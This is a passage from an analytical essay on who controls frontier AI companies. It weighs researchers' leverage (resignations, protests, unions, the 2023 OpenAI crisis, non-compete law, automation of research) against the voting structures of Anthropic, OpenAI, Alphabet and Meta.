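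Retention data have the same weakness. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. A high figure could come from loyalty to the company's mission or from unvested shares that were rising fast in value.

Researchers' accounts of their own motives can't settle whether pay changes what they do either. A rich employee who says she stays for the mission may be sincere, or may have come to believe what suits her. Someone who resigns on principle may also want a reputation or dislike the job. Stated motives do help predict how well people invent. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of scientists and engineers in industry with their patents, and found that those who said they were driven by intellectual challenge, independence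 and contributing to society produced more novel and influential patents. But this doesn't show whether they would oppose an employer who had made them rich.

### Shares promised to charity

Giving the money away ought to weaken P3, since a researcher who keeps none of her shares gains nothing personally when they rise. An Anthropic founder with an average holding of $19.7 billion who honored the pledge to give away 80% would donate about $15.8 billion and keep $3.9 billion. If the share price fell by 10% before anyone sold, the founder would still lose about $390 million, and the charities would lose about $1.6 billion.

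The founder would personally gain much less from a rise in the share price, but a founder who cares about those charities would still have almost as much reason to want one. Anthropic's matching scheme makes this effect stronger for early staff. Suppose someone hired before May 2024 has 100,000 vested shares. Without a pledge, a $10 rise in the price makes her $1 million richer. If she pledges half, the company's three-for-one match brings the charity's total to 200,000 shares. The same rise is then worth $500,000 to her and $2 million to the charity. If she values the charity's money as much as her own, the share price matters two and a half times as much to her after the pledge, at least until the charity sells.

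Staff can pledge only vested shares, so generous employees also have a reason to stay until more of their equity vests. A binding pledge weakens the owners' hold over an employee who cares only about her own wealth, but strengthens it over one who wants to fund vaccines or AI safety research and thinks the company's success is the surest way to do so.

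## When employees can overrule owners

Few researchers have enough votes to oppose their employer effectively, but nearly all of them can resign. P4, the premise that inventors cannot or will not overrule the owners, therefore depends partly on how much resignations would hurt the company.

In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied an entrepreneur who borrows money to buy machines and then runs them himself. If he breaks the contract, the lender can take the machines, but it cannot take his skills or force him to work, which is what "inalienable" means here. An employer is in much the same position as the lender. It can own the chips, the patents and the model weights, but the people who know how to use them can leave, so it has reason to fear losing them.

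In Hart and Moore's 1991 draft, the entrepreneur and the machines together earn 10 a year, and the machines are worth nothing without him. He can commit to work this year for 2, because the lender can seize the whole 10 if he breaks his promise at the end of the year. He cannot commit to the same pay for next year, because when that year starts he can threaten to quit before he has earned anything, and bargaining then raises his pay to 5.

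The 5 depends on how well each side could do without the other. If the lender could replace the entrepreneur and keep 8 after paying the replacement, it would accept no less than 8, leaving the entrepreneur at most 2. Hart and Moore also assumed that he could earn nothing without these machines. If another company had similar ones and offered him 7, he would want at least 7 to stay.

In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur who quits keeps whatever he saved in earlier years, much as a researcher normally keeps her vested shares. Companies partly address the threat to quit with unvested shares, which she would normally lose by leaving.

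### What makes the threat work

Changing a company's policy is harder than getting a raise. Staff have to make refusal more expensive for the owners than giving in. Suppose an AI company expects a $1 billion profit from a contract that 200 of its researchers want it to drop. Losing all 200 would delay its next model and cost it $5 billion. If the owners think the researchers are 80% likely to leave, refusing has an expected cost of $4 billion, so dropping the contract is cheaper.

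This threat works only if the researchers are hard to replace, can act together, and have somewhere to go with enough compute to continue their work. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails and the others hold.

| Situation | Cost to the company if they leave | Chance that they leave | Expected cost of refusing | Do the owners drop the $1 billion contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
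| All three conditions hold | $5 billion | 80% | $4 billion | Yes |
| The company can quickly hire good replacements | $0.5 billion | 80% | $0.4 billion | No |
| Only 20 of the 200 will act, and colleagues cover for them | $0.3 billion | 80% | $0.24 billion | No |
| No other employer has enough compute | $5 billion | 5% | $0.25 billion | No |

The owners can only guess at these chances, so they may give in to a bluff or ignore a sincere threat. If the contract were worth as much as $6 billion, they would keep it even when all three conditions held. They may also find something cheaper than dropping the contract, such as a pay raise or a new ethics committee that persuades half of the researchers to stay.

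### Google's military contracts

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

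Fewer than 5% of employees at Google's parent, Alphabet, signed the petition, but giving in was cheap. The first phase of the contract was worth about $9 million, according to press reports, although executives hoped for much more later. Google was also competing for AI researchers who had plenty of other offers, and it could not know how many more would quit after the first few.

The protest changed Google's actions more than the Pentagon's. Project Maven continued with other contractors, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

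The policy that staff had won lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and argued that companies needed to work with democratic governments. But Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned, argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a company could work with those governments and still refuse particular uses.

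Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. In a joint letter supporting Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees warned that officials hoped to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon deal within days.

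Turner tried a different method at Google. He judged that the company would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but would care about a few people it could not easily replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits on military use and a review body that the chief scientist would appoint. All of Google's AI staff would learn of any override by executives through a yearly report.

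In March Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief, together with memories of Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. Staff opposition therefore had some effect before anyone resigned. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never heard what they thought.

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that over 20 were directors or vice presidents. A news report the next day said Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" (Daily Sabah, *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*). The agreement says the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons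 without proper human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that legal experts thought this wording put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

The letter to Pichai eventually had about 1,000 signatures, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's employees. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The result was different partly because acting together had become harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

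Leaving had also become less useful as a protest. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so a researcher who objected but wanted to keep working on frontier models had few options besides Anthropic. Companies also faced harsher consequences for refusing the Pentagon, as Anthropic's treatment showed. But Google did not accept every military project. Turner noted that it had stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review.

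OpenAI's employees got a little more from their management. Employees protested over its deal and at least one senior employee resigned over it, but customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott makes it hard to tell how much the staff achieved by themselves.

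Dean had the best outside option of anyone in the Google dispute, since almost any technology company would have hired him. Turner inferred from the weak contract that Dean had never threatened to leave over it, but this is a guess, because Dean could have made the threat privately without success. When the two met in March, Dean did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive. Dean and three colleagues were founding a start-up. Pichai met them several times to try to keep them, and no public evidence connects their departure to the Pentagon deal. If Turner is right, the person with the most power over Google did not use it, which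 supports the "will not" half of P4.

### A union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, some DeepMind employees in London tried to unionise by asking Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as their representatives. They wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its old weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind employees around the world also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve Google's main products.

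Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) overstated the vote, because only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union took part. Of these, 98% backed the request to unionize. Talks with Google then failed. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes, to trigger a ballot of about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. In early December the ballot had not yet taken place. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number of staff at 1,200.

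A new British law makes organising easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

Winning the ballot would help staff act together, because Google would have to negotiate with a body representing all of them. It would not give them a legal say over military customers, since British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. Staff may find it easier to win a right to refuse particular projects than a ban on military contracts, because that right looks more like a working condition. Some staff did not wait for the result, including Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned over the contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

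### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

Staff had their clearest success at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had said it would hire them all and match their pay. Altman was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

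All three conditions for an effective threat held. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole staff, the staff acted together, and Microsoft had the compute and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*). A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

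The case is a weaker counterexample to P4 than it looks. The staff overruled the directors, who held the control rights and owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft and other investors had large economic rights but could not appoint or dismiss directors. They wanted stability, and most of them wanted Altman back. The employees therefore won against the board with the investors' support, and the case does not show whether they could have won against the investors.

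The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale would have fallen through if OpenAI had collapsed, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

Employees may have had motives other than money. The board had given them very little explanation, and many admired Altman. Others opposed his dismissal despite thinking badly of him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, accused him of "creating chaos" but wanted him to remain because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

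Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had spent months gathering evidence against Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the employees' letter. He testified that he had come to fear the dismissal could destroy the company (Daily Tribune, 2026, *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft*). Each of these people also had equity, so their statements cannot show how much they were concerned for the company and how much for their own wealth. Comparing the signers with those who refused would not help much, because more than nine in ten signed.

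Microsoft stood to gain either way. If Altman returned, it kept its investment of about $13 billion, and if the staff left, it could hire them. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reported that Nadella acknowledged helping Altman return but rejected suggestions that Microsoft had pressured the board. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, since an offer to hire everybody puts a board under pressure even without any demands. Without that offer, the staff would have needed months to raise money and rent compute for a new company, and some would probably have gone elsewhere.

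The threat also depended on the directors wanting to keep OpenAI alive. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A board that acted on that belief could have let the staff leave. In the example of the 200 researchers, owners with that belief would count the $5 billion loss as zero, or even as a gain.

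### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Pacing the Frontier, a public letter signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, appeared on 28 July 2026. It said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow that work down deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a programmer and blogger, later gave a total of 1,324.

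Staff and their employers both supported the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. An employer's support for a request to the government is little evidence of whether its staff could make it do something it didn't want to do.

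A critic could say that the letter let companies support limits without accepting any. The signers answered that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. If they are right, government action would achieve more than a walkout at one company, because its competitors would carry on and perhaps hire the people who left.

The letter may still make later protests easier, because people at rival companies now know how many others share their concern. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, did not give their names, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared their employers, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention online.

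### The law on leaving

An employee's threat to join a competitor is weaker if she has an enforceable non-compete clause, a contract term that bars her from working for competitors for a set time after she leaves. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872, which helped eight engineers leave Shockley in 1957 and start a competitor nearby. A California law in force since 2024 voids the clauses no matter where the employee signed them. People who sell a business are an exception, so a researcher who sells her start-up to an AI company may be less free to leave than one who took a job there.

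The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to impose a similar ban nationwide. It estimated that about 30 million workers, or one in five, had non-compete clauses. In April 2024 it adopted a rule against nearly all of them, but in August a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law still decides whether employers can enforce these clauses, which favours researchers in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

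In Britain, courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers also use garden leave, a notice period during which they pay the employee but keep her away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete terms of six months for some AI staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, and kept paying them during that time.

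A researcher on a year's paid leave loses no salary, but much of what she knows about the best current methods may be out of date when she starts her next job, so rivals will offer her less. The 2023 Microsoft plan would also have been much less convincing in London, because staff might have had to wait months to start work.

Paid leave protects a company less when a whole team leaves. If 200 researchers each earned $1 million a year and left together, the company would pay $200 million for a year in which they did no work, and its next model would still be late.

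### If AI does the research

Automation could remove the staff's power, even though the law does not. A company cannot own its researchers' skills, but Hart and Moore's problem largely disappears if it owns a model with similar skills. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The figure has several weaknesses. Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate it. Claude was still under human supervision when it "led" the work. It may also have led the more routine parts, so a quarter of the work may not be a quarter of the value. Two months later the company sold shares to the public, and signs of rapid progress could help it do so.

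Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the owners would still do better to give in to the 200 researchers in the example. Suppose Claude could do 26% of the research after they left, and the company's loss fell in proportion, from $5 billion to $3.7 billion. With an 80% chance of a walkout, refusing the researchers would have an expected cost of $2.96 billion, still far more than the $1 billion contract. Refusing would make financial sense only if AI could do more than 75% of the research without them.

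Other evidence suggests that AI systems are some way from that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and people still chose the research priorities. Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and these tests can go out of date within months.

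Automation can weaken employees' power to protest even before AI can do their jobs, because people who fear job cuts may keep quiet. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that job cuts linked to automation had already made it harder to organise the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven.

The opposing view is that automation makes the remaining experts more valuable. Suppose a research project takes one expert 100 hours. If AI does 90 of those hours of work at little cost, she can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. If she left, the company would now lose ten projects instead of one. This could happen in AI research if the hardest parts, such as choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a result is wrong, are the last to be automated. This view also fits Turner's belief that a few people matter far more than the rest.

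A small group of experts could act together more easily than 200 researchers, but owners could also keep them happy for less money. Paying ten people $50 million each to stay would cost $500 million, half of what the disputed contract earns. The other 190 would have lost most of their power, and the ten would lose theirs if AI later learned to do their part of the work as well.

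## Who holds the votes in frontier AI companies

If employees can seldom overrule the owners, it matters who the owners are and which of them can vote. P5, the premise that large companies that already existed own frontier AI, would be most plainly true if such companies held most of the votes. At Anthropic they hold no ordinary votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported that Amazon and Alphabet each own roughly a tenth of the company in non-voting shares.

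### Anthropic's five classes of shares

People who bought Anthropic shares at its listing in November 2026 got Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. Business partners such as Amazon hold most of the Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. About 5.6 billion of the 13.2 billion shares after the listing were Class N, so more than 40% of the total carried no vote on ordinary decisions.

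The seven co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. They also control Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share carries no right to profit but has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, its number of votes adjusts to keep this proportion. If Class A holders have 7.56 billion votes, the Class F share has about 7.59 billion, and if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about a billion votes too. Anthropic's founders would therefore keep their majority if the company kept selling shares, unlike Chen, the hypothetical founder with ten votes a share, who would eventually lose hers.

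Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four people can normally decide how the Class F share votes, as Protos pointed out. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach one, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

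The founders vote their own Class A shares separately. Financial Express put each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total votes, so with the Class F share, all seven voting together would have about 61%. Without it they would have about 22%, and other shareholders could outvote them.

Giving shares away does little to reduce this power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can still vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for charity). If all seven founders gave away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, their stake would fall from about 10% of the company to 2%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes, provided enough of the founders kept the minimum holding that Founder LLC requires.

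### The trust and the employees

Despite the founders' majority, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its power comes from the only Class T share, which has no economic rights. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust's power was designed to grow in stages, starting with a minority of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders elect the other three directors, two of whom are Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

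NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. The trust's directors have a one-seat majority, so all four would have to agree to dismiss him if the other three directors supported him.

According to the prospectus, employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no economic rights but carry a vote on "certain limited matters". Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. After reading the full document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. On his reading, the limited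 matters include the trust's own powers.

Mowshowitz also found that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours people who joined early. Someone hired in 2022 with 400,000 vested shares can pledge up to half of them, or 200,000. Someone hired in 2025 with 20,000 vested shares can pledge up to a quarter, or 5,000. If both pledge the maximum, the first has forty times as many votes as the second. A recruit with no vested shares can't pledge any.

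The table shows who can make each main decision. The row on a sale follows the usual rule in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Elect the other three directors | Normally any four founders, through the Class F share |
| Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | The board, so the trust's four directors if they all agree |
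| Release a model or hold it back | Managers, under the board's supervision |
| Sell or merge the company | The board has to approve it first, then the founders can pass or block it in the shareholder vote |
| Pass or defeat an ordinary shareholder proposal | Normally any four founders |
| Overrule the trust | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

An outside investor who bought every Class A share the founders don't own could not win any of these votes against the founders if they voted together.

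### When the founders' votes end

A founder leaves Founder LLC by dying, quitting Anthropic or selling too many shares, and the other founders can remove a founder "for cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process would take about eighteen months, but it may not happen for decades because the founders can have successors.

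The employees' Class E shares end at the same time. The trust would keep its four seats, and Class A shareholders would decide everything else. But according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, in which a buyer tries to gain control against the board's wishes, but most large American companies have since abandoned it.

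### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which it defines as developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and they expect safety to cost money at times. Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It gives the example of image and video generators, which it chose not to build so that it could use its compute for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

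These examples support the Class F share less than they seem to, because Anthropic made both decisions before its founders had any special votes. But Anthropic was private then and could choose its investors. A listed company cannot, and a fund that bought a few per cent of the shares might campaign for quicker releases. Founders who own a tenth of the shares would struggle to resist without extra votes. This is the usual defence of special voting shares, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described as common among technology companies. Anthropic borrowed the idea of a share with a variable number of votes from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose three founders have kept just under half of its votes.

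Anthropic also worries about a takeover. It has long been concerned about authoritarian governments gaining control of powerful AI. Nobody can buy control of the company on the stock market, but this protection would also stop a buyer who wanted to run it more safely.

The most basic objection is that seven people are too few to control a technology they describe as potentially catastrophic. Nobody outside the company chose them, and two are brother and sister. Protos remarked that investors have to take the founders' fitness "on faith". It also noted that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC, which suggests how much depends on a private decision about who counts as a founder. Defenders can answer that seven is better than one, since Amodei needs at least three of his colleagues to win a vote. The group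 has also stayed together since it left OpenAI, which is encouraging, but people who have always agreed may be a poor check on one another.

Investors also have little power over the people who run their company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported the prospectus's warning that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Investors knew this when they bought and could have paid less or stayed away, but the shares sold above the expected price. That is a good reason to accept shareholders' lack of power, but it doesn't apply to people who own no shares and could still be harmed by Anthropic's models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh those people's interests. However, under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so, and in a listed company they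 need at least $2 million of shares or 2% of the total.

That leaves the trust as the main protection for outsiders, and critics have doubted its power for years. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the rules could easily leave the trust with no practical power even if they were written in good faith. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors could still end the arrangement if enough of them agreed. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, the people best placed to overrule the trust are now the founders and staff, whom it exists to check.

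Anthropic can defend such an override, because a trust that nobody can overrule might make a disastrous mistake, and its trustees are no more accountable to the public than the founders are. Requiring the employees' agreement as well as the founders' also makes the override harder to use. How much harder depends on the staff who hold most of the Class E votes, who are mainly early colleagues of the founders.

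The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had 176,050 Anthropic shares, worth about $14.6 million at the listing price. Reuters reported that the one unnamed director would fill a seat elected by the founders and Class A shareholders. That would make the trust's four directors Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. Mowshowitz called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others and noted that the trust would have no majority without it. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, raised the question of whether the trust really elects most of the board and answered "Kinda."

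The trustees' expertise is a separate problem. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Choosing directors takes judgement about people more than technical skill, but trustees who rely on Anthropic's staff to explain a danger would find it hard to notice when the staff were wrong. Galbraith had a similar difficulty altering proposals that specialists had prepared for him.

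The trust has not yet openly opposed the founders over a major decision, so nobody knows how it would behave under pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that in 2023 Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried clients and investors that the crisis at OpenAI could not happen at his company. Yet four trust directors could dismiss Amodei much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's directors backed down only after staff threatened to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff might be able to overrule the trust by vote, without anyone having to resign.

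### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, and the non-profit still formally controls the business. Under an October 2025 agreement, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These percentages will have changed as OpenAI sold more shares. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake.

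Microsoft was therefore OpenAI's largest single shareholder but could not elect any directors. Its contracts with OpenAI give it other kinds of influence, but in votes alone, OpenAI fits P5 as poorly as Anthropic does.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, attached conditions to the agreement. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the company's board but has no seat on it.

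On paper, this is a stronger arrangement than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors. But when the agreement took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the company's board approved a risky release, they would have to overrule themselves to stop it. The attorneys general required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Two directors could object, but they could not outvote six colleagues who had already approved the decision as company directors.

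The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, its stake was worth about $130 billion, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on medicine or other charitable work. Its directors might reasonably accept that loss to avoid a catastrophe. They would find it harder to accept if the danger were uncertain, as it is in most of the decisions they are likely to face.

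Altman has unusually little formal power for the head of such a valuable company. He received no shares in the restructuring and has no founder's votes, and the foundation's directors could in principle dismiss him at any time. But most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 lost their own seats, and he now sits on both boards. His control depends on the loyalty of colleagues and investors, whereas the Anthropic founders' control depends on a clause in a charter. Loyalty can disappear faster than a charter clause, although in 2023 it proved stronger than the directors' legal powers.

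OpenAI's structure may also change again. It is expected to list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and investors may dislike buying shares that give them no say over directors. A critic quoted by Fortune said it would not surprise him if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms, adding that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Anthropic's sale is evidence that investors may not object, since they paid a record sum for shares with almost no power.

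### Alphabet's founders and the sale of DeepMind

Larry Page and Sergey Brin still controlled Alphabet in 2025, with a little over half of its votes and roughly 12% of its shares. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each. Since 2014 the company has also had Class C shares, which carry no votes, so it can give them to staff without reducing the founders' voting power. Neither man has a majority alone, so they need to vote together to control the company. They left their management jobs in 2019, and Sundar Pichai runs the company. Brin later returned to work on its AI models.

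Page and Brin meet the definition of founder-scientists because they started Google to develop their own research, but that research was on web search. Google's employees created its AI, and the founders of DeepMind are the best example of what happened when scientists gave up their votes.

The neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg, and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build AI that could match people at any intellectual task, and they had no product to sell. By 2013 they were competing for researchers with far richer companies. Facebook was interested in buying DeepMind, but in January 2014 the founders sold it to Google for a reported £400 million. They secured Google's promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for weapons.

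DeepMind's founders had strong bargaining power before the sale because they had at least two possible buyers and a team that was hard to copy. After the sale, they had to rely on promises from an owner who could not be outvoted. Google never published the ethics board's membership, and outsiders saw little sign of its work.

For several years DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It had good reason to refuse, because it had paid for years of research and would soon need the results. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

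The founders could still have resigned and started a new company, as the eight engineers did when they left Shockley. But they would have had to leave DeepMind's code and models behind and find another backer willing to spend hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Suleyman left, and joined Microsoft in 2024. Hassabis stayed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put him in charge of the combined group.

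The merger gave Hassabis far more compute and staff than an independent DeepMind could have had, and perhaps more influence over AI than he would have gained by keeping his shares. But Google could take that influence away. The promise he obtained in 2014 didn't stop Google from dropping its ban on AI for weapons in 2025, and he co-wrote the announcement. He may have changed his mind about military work, so his co-writing it doesn't prove that anyone forced him.

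Anthropic's founders started their company in the year DeepMind failed to win its independence. They sold Google non-voting shares instead of the whole company. By then investors were willing to risk far more on AI than in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, so DeepMind's founders might not have been able to get the same terms.

### Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg alone controls Meta. He owns about 13.6% of the shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes, so by the formula used for Chen he has 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.864), or 61%, of the votes. Proposals to give every share one vote have repeatedly failed at Meta's annual meetings, and such a proposal would get only 39% even if every other shareholder voted for it.

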